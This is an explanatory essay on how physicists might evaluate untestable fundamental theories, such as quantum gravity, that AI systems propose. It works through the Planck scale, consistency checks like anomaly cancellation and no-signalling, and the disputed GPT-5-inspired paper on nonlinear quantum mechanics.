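# How scientists could judge a fundamental theory proposed by a machine when no experiment can test it

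## Untestable theories and what judging one involves

A fundamental theory is a theory of the basic constituents and laws of nature that physicists cannot derive from any deeper theory they know. They normally decide whether to accept one by comparing its predictions with measurements. Some fundamental theories concern distances so short, or energies so high, that nobody can make the relevant measurements. The best-known examples are theories of quantum gravity, which describe gravity and quantum phenomena together. Physicists and philosophers have argued for decades over what else could count for or against such a theory. The question now matters in practice because AI systems do research-level calculations in theoretical physics and help to write papers that propose theories of this kind. The New York Times reporter Kenneth Chang wrote in Estadão's *Físicos correm contra a IA para resolver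 mistérios do Universo* that theorists already produce ideas that contradict one another yet fit every known result, and that it takes observation to find out which are wrong. Machines can produce new ideas much faster than anyone can make new observations.

### Two theories that do not fit together

General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time. Matter and energy bend spacetime, and a body that nothing else pushes follows the straightest available path through it, which is why planets go round the Sun. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) stresses that Einstein started from abstract principles of symmetry and not from data about Mercury's orbit. The tests came afterwards, and the theory has passed them all. The coordinates used to label points of spacetime have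 no physical content, so anyone may relabel all the points smoothly and still describe the same world. This symmetry is called diffeomorphism invariance, and it matters a good deal for quantum gravity.

Quantum field theory describes particles as excitations of fields that obey quantum mechanics. An electron is a ripple in an electron field that fills all of space, and a photon is a ripple in the electromagnetic field. Quantum systems need not have definite properties. For example, a particle can be in a superposition of two places, and the theory then gives only the probability of finding it in either. The Standard Model is a quantum field theory that covers all the known particles and every known force except gravity. Its most accurate prediction, for the magnetism of the electron, agrees with measurement to about one part in a trillion.

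General relativity and quantum mechanics both work wherever anyone has checked them. Einstein's equations tie the curvature of spacetime to the matter in it, but it's unclear how spacetime curves when a speck of dust is in two places at once. If it curves around the speck's average position, a passing body falls toward a spot between the two places, where nobody will ever find the speck. If spacetime is also in a superposition of two shapes, gravity needs a quantum theory.

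The obvious way to get a quantum theory of gravity is to "quantise" the classical theory, which means turning its variables into quantum ones, as physicists did for electromagnetism. Calculations in quantum field theory add up fluctuations at arbitrarily short distances, and the sums often come out infinite. In the Standard Model, physicists can absorb the infinities into about two dozen constants, measure those once, and predict everything else. A fixed set of constants isn't enough for gravity, because its strength grows with energy and further steps of the approximation keep bringing in new kinds of infinities that need new constants. At ordinary energies the extra terms are far too small to matter, so physicists can still calculate quantum corrections to gravity. But at high enough energies all the terms matter, and physicists would have to make infinitely many measurements before predicting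 anything.

There are also conceptual difficulties, several of which Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, describes in a November 2026 essay, *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (Oppenheim 2026). The order in which one writes two quantities matters in quantum theory but not in classical theory, so a single classical theory has several quantum versions that disagree. As Oppenheim remarks, "Nature never quantised a classical theory." A quantum version of general relativity is also not guaranteed to reproduce the original theory when quantum effects are small. And one of the conditions that gravity places on a quantum state implies that the state never changes, which leaves it unclear how time fits in. Quantum field theory in its usual form avoids this last problem by assuming a fixed background spacetime, which general relativity does not have.

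### How far away the Planck scale is

A short argument gives the energy at which the quantum effects of gravity should become strong. In quantum theory, a probe of energy E can resolve distances down to about ħc/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. In general relativity, an energy E squeezed into a region of size GE/c⁴ or so, where G is Newton's constant, collapses into a black hole. As the energy goes up, the distance that the probe can resolve shrinks and the black hole grows. The two are equal when

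ħc/E = GE/c⁴, that is, when E = √(ħc⁵/G).

With ħ = 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s, c = 3.00 × 10⁸ m/s and G = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², the quantity under the root is 3.8 × 10¹⁸ J². Its root, the Planck energy, is 1.96 × 10⁹ J, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV (a GeV, a billion electronvolts, is the usual unit in particle physics). This is roughly the energy in a car's full tank of petrol, but it is difficult to get that much into a single subatomic particle.

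The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the most powerful accelerator in the world, collides protons at about 1.4 × 10⁴ GeV. The Planck energy is about 9 × 10¹⁴ times that. For magnets of a given strength, the energy of a circular accelerator is proportional to its radius. The LHC has a radius of 4.3 km, so an accelerator that reached the Planck energy would need a radius of about 4 × 10¹⁵ km, or some 400 light-years. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores the energy that protons radiate away as they turn. A popular Chinese account, Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), gives figures of the same order of magnitude, with about 10¹⁵ times the LHC's energy and a radius of hundreds of light-years.

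Better detectors at today's energies would not help much either, because quantum corrections from gravity to a collision at energy E are of order (E/E_P)², where E_P is the Planck energy. At the LHC, that is about 10⁻³⁰.

### What "untestable" can mean

A theory is testable if it makes some difference, however indirect, to data that someone can collect. The things it describes need not be directly observable. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026) point out in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* that physicists never observe a quark or a Higgs boson directly, but infer such particles from statistical deviations in detector data. A theory can fail to be testable in at least three ways, and people tend to use the word "untestable" for all of them.

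- **No instrument exists yet.** Suppose a theory implies a new particle with a mass of 20,000 GeV. The LHC cannot make it. CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, has studied a ring 91 km around that could eventually collide protons at roughly 10⁵ GeV and might well make it. What is missing is money and a few decades.
- **No instrument could exist.** Suppose a theory describes the structure of space at a tenth of the Planck length, which is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m. By the argument above, a probe sharp enough to resolve such detail has enough energy to form a black hole larger than the detail, and more energy only makes the black hole bigger. This is a much stronger obstacle than the size of the ring. (It does assume that general relativity and quantum theory both still hold at energies where nobody has checked either.)
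- **Nobody has extracted a prediction yet.** In string theory, particles are vibrations of tiny strings. The theory allows roughly 10⁵⁰⁰ possible universes, by the figure that Huxiu gives, and nobody knows whether ours is among them. A better instrument would have no number to check. Progress here has to come from mathematics.

A single theory can suffer from all of these at once, in different parts. String theory does.

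The label also has a way of expiring. Whether gravity is quantum at all looked for a long time like a question for the Planck energy. In 2017 Sougato Bose and colleagues, and independently Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral, proposed an experiment on it that would fit in a laboratory. In Bose's version two tiny diamonds, each of about 10⁻¹⁴ kg, fall side by side for a couple of seconds. The experimenters put each diamond into a superposition of two positions a fraction of a millimetre apart, and shield the pair so that only gravity acts between them. That gives four combinations of positions, and in one of them the diamonds are closest, about 0.2 mm apart, and so have the lowest gravitational energy. In quantum theory energy sets the rate at which the phase of a state advances (the phase is the point that its wave has reached in its cycle). Over a time t, gravity shifts the phase of a pair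 of masses m at a distance d by about

Gm²t/(ħd),

which for these masses, 0.2 mm and 2.5 seconds comes to 0.8 radians, easily enough to notice. Because the shift depends on where both diamonds are, it entangles them: measurements on the two then show correlations that no pair of separate, unentangled objects could produce.

The inference relies on a theorem that two objects cannot become entangled if they interact only through a classical intermediary. If the diamonds become entangled and they interacted only through gravity, then gravity is not classical.

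A bench experiment could do the job of a ring of 400 light-years because its long duration makes up for the missing energy. The phase is also equal to (m/m_P)² × (ct/d), where m_P is the Planck mass, 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ kg. The squared ratio is only about 2 × 10⁻¹³, but ct/d is about 4 × 10¹², since light could cross the gap some four trillion times while the diamonds fall.

Nobody has done the experiment. In 2025 a group in Vienna showed interference with sodium clusters of roughly 3 × 10⁻²² kg, but the diamonds would be tens of millions of times heavier. According to Huxiu, there are many proposals for indirect tests in general but meagre results. Oppenheim is working on a serious alternative, a "postquantum" theory in which gravity stays classical but has randomness built in, so the diamonds would not become entangled. That theory can also be tested in the laboratory, because it implies that the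 longer a mass can stay in superposition, the more its weight must fluctuate, and experimenters can put limits on both.

Detecting entanglement would also not help physicists choose between string theory and its main rival, loop quantum gravity (in which space comes in discrete pieces). The experiment probes gravity at its very weakest, where the two theories should give the same answer. Some physicists also dispute the premise that gravity acts through a local go-between. Still, with only some theoretical work, the proposal showed that a question that seemed to need an impossible instrument needs one that would be very difficult to build. When someone calls a theory untestable, it therefore helps to ask which of its claims they mean.

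### Three verdicts

"Accepting" a theory is ambiguous too, since a community of physicists can decide that a theory is worth working on, probably right, or reliable enough to build on. Quite a few disputes about string theory seem to be between people who use the word in different senses.

Calling a theory worth working on is a decision about time and money, and it can be sensible even when the theory is probably wrong. A physicist who gives an idea one chance in twenty may reasonably risk five years on it if success would be very valuable and the alternatives look worse.

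Physicists sometimes believe that a claim is probably right without a direct test. In 1974 Stephen Hawking applied quantum field theory to the curved spacetime around a black hole and found that the hole should glow faintly. Nobody has seen this glow from a real black hole. A black hole as heavy as the Sun would have a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K, far below the 2.7 K of the radiation that fills space. Most theorists believe the glow exists anyway, largely because several different derivations give the same result. The philosopher Richard Dawid has defended non-empirical support for theories more generally, but his critics think it lets theorists judge their own work.

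Building on a theory means using it in other work without checking it again, so a mistake in the theory spreads to everything that depends on it. A theory does not have to be right to be used this way. Engineers still steer spacecraft with Newton's law of gravity, more than a century after general relativity replaced it, because tests have shown where Newton's law fails and by how much. Nobody can know this about a theory that cannot be tested, so reliance is the hardest of the verdicts to justify, in some ways harder than belief.

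In practice physicists move from one verdict to another without saying so. Hawking's calculation fixed the formula for black hole entropy, which is proportional to the area of the hole's horizon. Theorists now build on that result by expecting any quantum theory of gravity to explain the formula by counting the hole's quantum states, and they rate a candidate lower if it cannot. This may well be justified, but no measurement of a black hole's entropy supports it.

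### Where machine-made physics stood in late 2026

AI systems had by then become extremely good at well-defined calculations. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 unpublished research problems in *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026). Low scores on older physics tests seem to have been mostly due to flaws in the tests. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that physicists from Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers that graders had marked wrong and found only 12 physics errors.

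AI agents do much worse on whole research projects. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), 42 physicists turned their own research into 56 tasks in which an AI agent has to read the literature, make a plan, carry it out and write the paper. The best of the 26 set-ups they tried passed 46 of its 168 attempts, about 27%. After reading the attempts, the researchers blamed the failures mainly on loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, and less on gaps in knowledge. This fits how Daniel Harlow, who works on black holes and quantum gravity at MIT, described the field to reporters. He said that most of the effort goes into deciding what to do, and that he may have finished 95% of the work by the time there is something to calculate (quoted in Huxiu).

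No AI had yet led a major discovery in physics that the field agreed on. Chandra and colleagues wrote in October that autonomous agents "have not achieved a notable breakthrough" in theoretical physics, and the Huxiu article reached the same conclusion on 4 December. The closest results are mathematical. OpenAI's models proved that a type of quantum field theory at the core of the Standard Model exists as a mathematical object, but physicists had already trusted that theory for decades because of experiments. Anthropic's model Claude settled two open problems about black holes, but Anthropic conceded that neither result directly describes our universe. The one candidate for a new fundamental theory was a November paper on quantum gravity that a Stanford physicist wrote with GPT-6 Astra. *Jonathan Oppenheim, experto en gravedad cuántica, advierte sobre el supuesto avance* (Campos Ortiz, 2026)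 reported on 6 December that Oppenheim flatly rejected it.

In July, Shalyt and colleagues reported that they had found no case of an AI making a discovery in physics through a new principle or a new mathematical framework. They say the remaining theories may be too complicated or impossible to test, for humans and machines alike. To find out, they suggest training a model only on material from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it arrives at something like general relativity. If models can pass such tests but still produce nothing comparable about the real world, the bottleneck may be in physics rather than in AI.

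## Internal consistency checks

A theory about scales that no experiment can reach may still contradict itself or a principle that physicists aren't prepared to give up. Physicists can check for both by calculation alone, and such calculations have ruled out many proposals. However, contradicting a principle shows that a theory is wrong only if the principle holds at the scale the theory describes.

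### Probabilities that add up to one

A quantum state assigns a complex number, called an amplitude, to each possible outcome of a measurement. The probability of an outcome is the squared size of its amplitude, and the probabilities must always add up to one. If a matrix U turns the state now into the state later, it must therefore satisfy U†U = 1, where U† is U with its rows and columns swapped and each entry replaced by its complex conjugate. Physicists call this requirement unitarity.

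To check a theory of particles, theorists calculate the amplitudes for every possible outcome of a collision. The theory fails if a probability exceeds one or if some state has a negative probability. Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of radioactive beta decay is the classic example. In this theory, four particles meet at a point, and the amplitude grows with the collision energy E roughly as G_F E², where G_F is a measured constant, 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ GeV⁻². The amplitude reaches one at about 290 GeV. Because the theory works very well at low energies, physicists concluded that it was incomplete and that something new had to appear below that energy. This turned out to be the W boson, which has a mass of 80 GeV.

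For gravity the corresponding amplitude grows as (E/E_P)², so the same reasoning gives the Planck energy as the scale at which general relativity, treated as a quantum field theory, needs a replacement. It doesn't show what that replacement is.

### Charges that have to cancel

An anomaly occurs when quantum effects break a symmetry of a classical theory. Some anomalies are harmless, including one that explains how fast a particle called the neutral pion decays into two photons. An anomaly in a gauge symmetry makes a theory inconsistent, because a gauge symmetry is a redundancy in the description that theorists rely on to remove unphysical states of the force-carrying particles. Some of those states have negative probability. If quantum effects break the symmetry, the states return and unitarity fails.

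For a force like electromagnetism, the calculation reduces to one process, in which three force particles attach to a closed loop of a matter particle. Each attachment contributes a factor of the charge, so each kind of matter particle contributes its charge cubed, and the cubes must add up to zero. In a similar process, two of the three attached particles are gravitons. Gravity acts on everything alike, so each kind of matter particle contributes only its charge, and the charges must also add up to zero.

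In the Standard Model, the relevant charge is hypercharge, which combines with a particle's weak charge to give its electric charge. Left-handed and right-handed particles (the hand describes how they spin relative to their motion) have different hypercharges and enter the sums with opposite signs. The usual bookkeeping therefore lists only left-handed ones and counts each right-handed particle as its left-handed antiparticle. One generation of matter, consisting of the up and down quarks, the electron and its neutrino, then looks like this:

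| Left-handed particles | States | Hypercharge | Share of the sum | Share of the sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up and down quarks, three colours each | 6 | 1/6 | 1 | 1/36 |
| Up antiquark | 3 | −2/3 | −2 | −32/36 |
| Down antiquark | 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 4/36 |
| Neutrino and electron | 2 | −1/2 | −1 | −9/36 |
| Positron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 36/36 |
| Total | 15 | | 0 | 0 |

The cubed hypercharges of the quarks sum to −27/36, and those of the electron, neutrino and positron sum to +27/36, so the total is zero. A world with these forces but only the quarks would be inconsistent.

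One can also run the argument backwards. Call the five hypercharges q, u, d, l and e, in the order of the table, and pretend not to know them. Loops that involve the strong and weak forces add two more conditions, 2q + u + d = 0 and 3q + l = 0. The plain sum then gives e = 6q, and the sum of cubes reduces to

q(ud + 8q²) = 0.

Except in the special case q = 0, this makes u and d equal to 2q and −4q, in either order. With q = 1/6 (the overall scale is a convention), these are 1/3 and −2/3, the actual values. So consistency explains why the charges of the proton and the electron balance exactly, which experiments have confirmed to about one part in 10²¹.

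This impressive result depends on the list of particles. Many physicists suspect that there is also a right-handed neutrino, because neutrinos have mass. If there is, and its hypercharge is left open, the equations have a continuous range of solutions and no longer guarantee the balance. Any pair of left-handed particles with opposite charges adds nothing to either sum, so a theory can include any number of such pairs and still pass. Each generation also passes the check separately, so although nature has three generations, a theory with seventeen would pass too.

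### The calculation that revived string theory

In the early 1980s only a few physicists worked on string theory. The versions that looked promising needed ten dimensions and supersymmetry, a symmetry that pairs matter particles with force particles. In ten dimensions, the loop that can make a theory inconsistent has six particles attached to it. Most experts expected the string theories with forces like those of the Standard Model to fail the check.

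In the summer of 1984 Michael Green and John Schwarz found that part of the anomaly cancels against a quite different process, the exchange of a particle that string theory contains anyway. The rest cancels only if the gauge group, the symmetry group of the forces, meets two conditions. It must have exactly 496 force particles, and a certain sum of sixth powers of the charges must reduce to products of lower powers. Take the group SO(N) of rotations in N dimensions, which has N(N − 1)/2 force particles. The second condition requires N = 32, and 32 × 31/2 is 496. Nobody had a reason to expect the two conditions to agree. The other group that works is E8 × E8, two copies of a group with 248 force particles each. (The arithmetic also allows two groups that consist largely of copies of electromagnetism, which physicists ruled out on other grounds in 2010.)

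No string theory with the group E8 × E8 existed at the time. David Gross and three colleagues at Princeton constructed one within months. Hundreds of physicists moved into the field over the next couple of years, without any new experimental evidence. Most of them had considered the theory a curiosity, but now they thought it was worth working on, and quite a few quickly came to think it was probably right.

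The calculation supports the first of these steps much better than the second. It showed that string theory had passed a test it could easily have failed, but it did not compare string theory with anything outside the family of ten-dimensional supersymmetric theories. Even within ten dimensions, the list is short only if supersymmetry is assumed. In 1986 theorists found a ten-dimensional string theory without supersymmetry, with the group SO(16) × SO(16), whose anomalies also cancel.

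### Whether any theory satisfies the axioms

A list of requirements can also contain a contradiction that no single calculation reveals. Mathematicians rule this out by constructing at least one theory that meets every requirement. The usual axioms of quantum field theory include the symmetries of special relativity, a state of lowest energy, and the independence of measurements that no light signal could connect. Theories of particles that never interact satisfy these axioms easily, so the question is whether a theory with interactions does too.

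The standard method is to replace spacetime with a grid, on which every sum is finite, and then shrink the spacing to zero. One has to prove that the theory approaches a limit and that the particles in the limit still interact. James Glimm, Arthur Jaffe and others proved this for some theories in two and three spacetime dimensions, starting in the late 1960s. In four dimensions, the simplest candidate is a single field whose particles repel one another on contact. Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved around 2020 that these particles no longer interact in the limit. Physicists had calculated with this theory for decades, and their approximations gave no sign of the problem at ordinary energies. The existence proof that OpenAI's models found, for the field theory at the core of the Standard Model, answers the same kind of question. Such a proof shows that a theory is coherent, but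 the two-dimensional theories are also coherent and don't describe our world.

### Faster-than-light signals

Some theories conserve probability but still let people send messages faster than light. Nonlinear quantum mechanics is the best-studied example, and it is also the subject of an early physics paper whose main idea came from an AI.

In ordinary quantum mechanics, the rule by which a state changes does not depend on the state. The rule is linear, meaning that if A turns into A′ and B into B′, a superposition of A and B turns into the same superposition of A′ and B′. In 1989 the physicist Steven Weinberg proposed a theory in which the rule depends slightly on the state, because he wanted a rival to test quantum mechanics against. Physics Today reported his call for high-precision tests that October in *Does Quantum Mechanics Have Nonlinear Terms?*. In his theory, the frequency at which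 an atom switches between two states shifts with the proportions of the two in its superposition. *Atomic Physics Tests of Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, by Bollinger, Heinzen and colleagues, describes experiments at the US standards institute NIST that found no such shift above about 10 microhertz. That limit is equivalent to an energy of 4 × 10⁻²⁰ eV, less than one part in 10²⁶ of the energy that binds a particle in an atomic nucleus.

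Nicolas Gisin raised the theoretical objection in 1990, and Bassi and Hejazi (2014) go through it step by step in *No-faster-than-light-signaling implies linear evolutions. A re-derivation*. Alice and Bob are far apart and share many pairs of entangled particles. Bob can measure his particles in either of two ways. One leaves each of Alice's particles pointing up or down, and the other leaves each pointing left or right, with equal odds in both cases. In standard quantum mechanics, Alice cannot tell these mixtures apart by any measurement, because the same density matrix (the table of numbers that determines the statistics of all her measurements) describes both.

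Now suppose that a nonlinear rule acts on Alice's particles, turning up into right and down into left, but also turning right into up and leaving left unchanged. No linear rule could do all of this. Alice then checks whether each particle points up or down. If Bob measured in the first way, her particles now point right or left, and she finds "up" half the time. If he measured in the second way, half of them point up and half point left, and she finds "up" three quarters of the time. With a few dozen pairs she can tell what Bob did, however far away he is.

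The argument assumes that Bob's measurement instantly changes the state of Alice's particle, and that the later evolution is deterministic and depends only on that state. Rejecting either assumption could avoid the signalling problem. Joseph Polchinski, who found the problem independently, considered rejecting the first and adopting Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, in which every result of a measurement exists in its own branch. *Causality Violation and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (2014) recounts that the nonlinearity then lets experimenters in different branches communicate, through what Polchinski called an "Everett phone". Weinberg gave up on the theory.

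Bassi and Hejazi point to theories that avoid faster-than-light signalling because states evolve nonlinearly and at random while the density matrix still evolves linearly. Oppenheim's theory of classical gravity with built-in randomness is one example. Rembieliński and Caban (2019), in *Nonlinear evolution and signaling*, found a class of deterministic nonlinear rules that also do not allow signalling. *Different interpretations of quantum mechanics make different predictions in non-linear quantum mechanics* (2017) describes a nonlinear version of quantum mechanics in which the result of a measurement affects the rest of the world no faster than light.

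Kaplan and Rajendran (2021), in *A Causal Framework for Non-Linear Quantum Mechanics*, revived the subject by accepting the Everett phone. They start from quantum field theory and add to each force field its average over the whole quantum state, multiplied by a small number ε. A faint extra field from charges in other branches then acts on a charged particle. This extra field spreads no faster than light and measurements never collapse the state, so Kaplan and Rajendran argue that Bob cannot signal faster than light.

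Experiments can also test whether an Everett phone is possible. In *An Improved Bound on Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, Melnychuk, Giaccone and colleagues (2024) used random bits from a quantum processor. If a bit was 1, their computer switched on a powerful radio source. If it was 0, the source stayed off and they used a very cold amplifier to check for a signal at exactly the time when the source would be on in the other branch. They detected nothing, which limits ε to about 10⁻¹², a bound about forty times tighter than the previous experiment's. But Kaplan and Rajendran had already pointed out that such an experiment could miss the effect even if ε were large. The average runs over the state of the entire universe, so if our world makes up only a tiny part of that state, as standard theories of the early universe suggest, the extra field is weaker by the same factor.

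### The condition that GPT-5 proposed

In 2025 Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published a paper in *Physics Letters B* that tried to settle which nonlinear theories are compatible with relativity. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, a post about the paper, Hsu wrote that the main idea came from OpenAI's GPT-5. He had been questioning several models about a 2014 paper of his own when GPT-5 suggested a new approach. He then had some models generate the steps of the argument and others check them. The physics paper's acknowledgements describe a smaller role for AI, mainly checking results, formatting and exploring related work.

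GPT-5's suggestion starts from the fact that relativity has no universal "now". Physicists can cut spacetime into successive moments in many ways, and a theory's predictions must not depend on the cut. Sin-Itiro Tomonaga and Julian Schwinger built this into quantum field theory in the 1940s. In their version, one can push the present forward a little at one place, x, while leaving it alone elsewhere. If x and another place y are too far apart for light to connect them, pushing forward at x and then at y must give the same state as doing it the other way round:

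[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0.

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state, δ/δσ(x) stands for the push at x, and the square brackets mean the difference between the two orders. In a linear theory, the condition holds if the energy densities at x and y commute, that is, if their order does not matter. A nonlinear theory has extra terms, because a push at y changes the state and so may change the rule at x. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, worked out these terms and applied the condition to three theories. Kaplan and Rajendran's theory failed, and so did a version of Weinberg's theory with effects spread out over space. A strictly local version of Weinberg's theory passed, on the assumption that distant quantities commute. Hsu argued that nonlinear evolution would stop them from commuting, so this version would eventually fail too.

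Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the condition tests for the wrong property. It rejects both linear and nonlinear theories if their rule at one point involves quantities at other points.

| Theory | Linear | Local | GPT-5's condition | Faster-than-light signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard quantum field theory | Yes | Yes | Passes | No |
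| Linear theory with action at a distance | Yes | No | Fails | Yes |
| Weinberg's, local version | No | Yes | Passes | Yes, if measurement collapses the state |
| Kaplan and Rajendran's | No | No | Fails | Disputed |

The third row is the damaging one because it concerns Weinberg's theory, which Gisin had addressed 35 years earlier. Oppenheim's example is a pair of particles with opposite spins, where the rule for Bob's particle depends on its average spin. At first the average is zero, so the nonlinear term vanishes. When Alice measures her particle and finds it pointing up, Bob's now points down and the term switches on. This effect depends on entanglement and measurement, and neither appears in GPT-5's condition.

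Kajuri was kinder in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He thought the idea was neat and apparently new, although Hsu had given GPT-5 a strong hint about where to look. He also thought the condition could still be useful against theories like Kaplan and Rajendran's, whose nonlocality is hidden in how the rule depends on the state. His more serious worry was a 1999 result by Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan, which GPT-5 had missed. They showed that in more than two spacetime dimensions, even for particles that don't interact, evolution between arbitrary cuts generally isn't a unitary operation on the usual space of states. The equation Hsu started from may therefore not be well defined.

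Hsu answered both critics. He told Kajuri that the 1999 result concerns evolution over long stretches, while the condition needs only tiny pushes. Varadarajan, whom Kajuri then consulted, said that the tiny pushes are ill-defined as well. Hsu pointed out to Oppenheim that Kaplan and Rajendran's theory does fail the condition, and suggested that the condition might be stronger than Oppenheim thought. This is a fair point about a theory whose status was open, but Oppenheim considers that theory outside the scope of the method. Hsu's reply also doesn't address the local version of Weinberg's theory.

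Hsu argued against that version by claiming that distant quantities stop commuting, but Lajos Diósi, who has worked on nonlinear quantum theories since the 1980s, showed that they still commute. The evolution depends on the initial state, but once that state is given, the evolution is an ordinary unitary operation, which preserves commutation relations. Diósi therefore called Hsu's central claim incorrect in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026). In September he gave a more general argument in *Unitary equivalence of Schrödinger and Heisenberg pictures survives in nonlinear quantum mechanics* (2026). Oppenheim says that the local theory violates relativity, whereas Diósi says that its equations respect relativity and that the signalling appears only when someone measures entangled particles. Both agree that GPT-5's condition cannot exclude the theory.

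The paper had passed peer review, but that is weak evidence that it was right. Most of the algebra is fine. The error is in what the paper concludes from the algebra, and a referee who follows the derivation line by line can easily miss it. Oppenheim missed it at first too. His blog post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) originally complained only that the paper was unnecessary, and he added the more serious charge after a closer look. The leading AI models of the time also missed the flaw when they reviewed the paper, and found it only after he pointed them to it. Peter Woit wrote in *Theoretical Physics Slop* that the paper is not obvious nonsense and that even an expert needs some effort to find what is wrong. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied that hundreds of papers by humans on the foundations of quantum mechanics confuse nonlocality with nonlinearity or make similar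 mistakes. She is probably right, which makes acceptance by a journal weaker evidence that any paper is correct, whether a human or a machine produced it.

### How much the checks leave standing

After 35 years of work on nonlinear quantum mechanics, the signalling check has excluded the simplest theories. Stochastic theories, theories without collapse and a few special deterministic ones remain. This result is fairly typical, because someone who wants to keep a theory can usually find an assumption to drop.

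Chodos and Purtova (2026), in *Analytic and Numerical Investigation of a Proposed Non-linear Extension of Quantum Mechanics*, argue that experiment should decide whether faster-than-light communication is possible, and that nobody should reject a theory in advance for allowing it. (They also believe that nobody carried out the tests Weinberg proposed, but researchers at NIST did.) Most physicists would answer that relativity has passed every test so far. That reply is strong for atoms in a laboratory but weaker at the Planck scale, where spacetime itself may be in a superposition and it is unclear what "faster than light" means. *Non-factor quantum dynamics and relativity* (2026) takes the argument that relativity requires quantum mechanics to be linear and extends it to systems of the kind that arise in superpositions of geometries, but it still assumes relativity.

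The most ambitious attempts to get from consistency to a single theory go under the name "bootstrap". The idea is to write down general principles and find every scattering amplitude that obeys them, without assuming that strings exist. One target is a formula that Gabriele Veneziano wrote down in 1968, before anyone knew that it described strings:

A(s, t) = Γ(−s) Γ(−t) / Γ(−s − t).

Here s is the squared energy of a collision and t measures how far the particles are deflected, both in suitable units. The function Γ extends the factorial to all numbers and is infinite at zero and at the negative integers. Each infinity at s = 0, 1, 2 and so on corresponds to a particle that the collision can create, so there are infinitely many particles, with evenly spaced squared masses. When s and t are both whole numbers, two infinities multiply, a product that the exchange of particles cannot produce,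 but the denominator is also infinite there and cancels one of them.

The known checks for collisions with two particles in and two particles out do not single out string theory. Clifford Cheung and Grant Remmen found whole families of alternatives to Veneziano's formula that also pass them, including some whose masses can be chosen almost freely. In 2023, Cheung and Remmen worked with Nima Arkani-Hamed and Carolina Figueiredo on collisions with more particles, whose amplitudes must split consistently into simpler ones. String theory met this requirement, but several of the alternatives did not.

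In *Strings from Almost Nothing* (2025), Cheung, Remmen, Francesco Sciotti and Michele Tarquini went further and derived Veneziano's formula, together with its counterpart for gravity, from a short list of assumptions. The result depends mainly on two of them. The amplitude must fall faster than any power of the energy at high energies, and it must be zero only where it has to be to cancel a double infinity. The first assumption excludes ordinary quantum field theories, since their amplitudes never fall that fast. Such a rapid fall would make gravity well behaved at short distances, but no experiment supports it, and a physicist who thinks that gravity is classical or that space comes in pieces has no reason to accept it. The second assumption is a demand for simplicity, because an amplitude with an extra zero need not violate unitarity or relativity. The derivation also holds only when the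 strings interact weakly.

Andrea Guerrieri, João Penedones and Pedro Vieira avoided that last restriction in *Where Is String Theory?* (2021). They assumed unitarity, relativity and the maximum possible amount of supersymmetry in ten dimensions, then calculated which values the first correction to Einstein's gravity can take. Their numerical results allow any value above roughly 0.13, in units set by the strength of gravity. String theory can produce every value from about 0.139 upward, which is nearly the whole allowed range. But different theories can give the same value for this correction, and physicists observe only four large dimensions and have so far found no supersymmetry.

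## Recovering the physics already known

A theory can be free of contradictions and still not describe our world. The easiest way to connect an untestable theory with observation is through the theories it is meant to replace. General relativity has passed every test so far, so a deeper theory that makes nearly the same predictions in the tested situations also passes those tests, without any need to repeat the measurements.

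Philosophers call this demand the generalised correspondence principle. In the version that Karen Crowther gives in *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?* (2025), two theories that apply to the same situations must have approximately the same results there. Usually the new theory has some quantity that is tiny wherever people have tested the old one, and the new equations turn into the old ones as that quantity goes to zero. Physicists call such a regime a known limit. In special relativity the quantity is v/c, the speed of a body divided by the speed of light. The energy of motion of a mass m is

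(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) mc² = ½mv² (1 + ¾v²/c² + …),

and the first term on the right is Newton's formula. For a bullet at a kilometre per second, the correction is less than one part in 10¹¹. The expansion therefore also shows why nobody noticed that Newton was wrong, and at what speeds they would have.

### Newton's gravity inside Einstein's

In general relativity, a table of numbers called the metric converts differences in coordinates into the times that clocks record and the lengths that rulers measure. Its time-time component, g_tt, determines how fast a clock at rest ticks. Where gravity is weak and its sources move slowly, Einstein's equations give

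g_tt = −(1 + 2Φ/c²),

where Φ is Newton's gravitational potential, equal to −GM/r at a distance r from a mass M. The small quantity is now Φ/c². Its size is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the surface of the Earth and 2 × 10⁻⁶ at the surface of the Sun.

A freely falling body takes the path on which its own clock records the most time. Compared with a clock far away, a clock moving at a low speed v ticks at the rate

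√(1 + 2Φ/c² − v²/c²) ≈ 1 + (Φ − ½v²)/c².

(The metric also describes the curvature of space, but for a slow body this is multiplied by v²/c² and drops out.) To record the most time, the body has to make the total of ½v² − Φ over its trip as small as possible. This is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, for each kilogram of the body. Physicists had known since the eighteenth century that the path with the smallest total is the one that obeys Newton's law of motion,

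d²x/dt² = −∇Φ.

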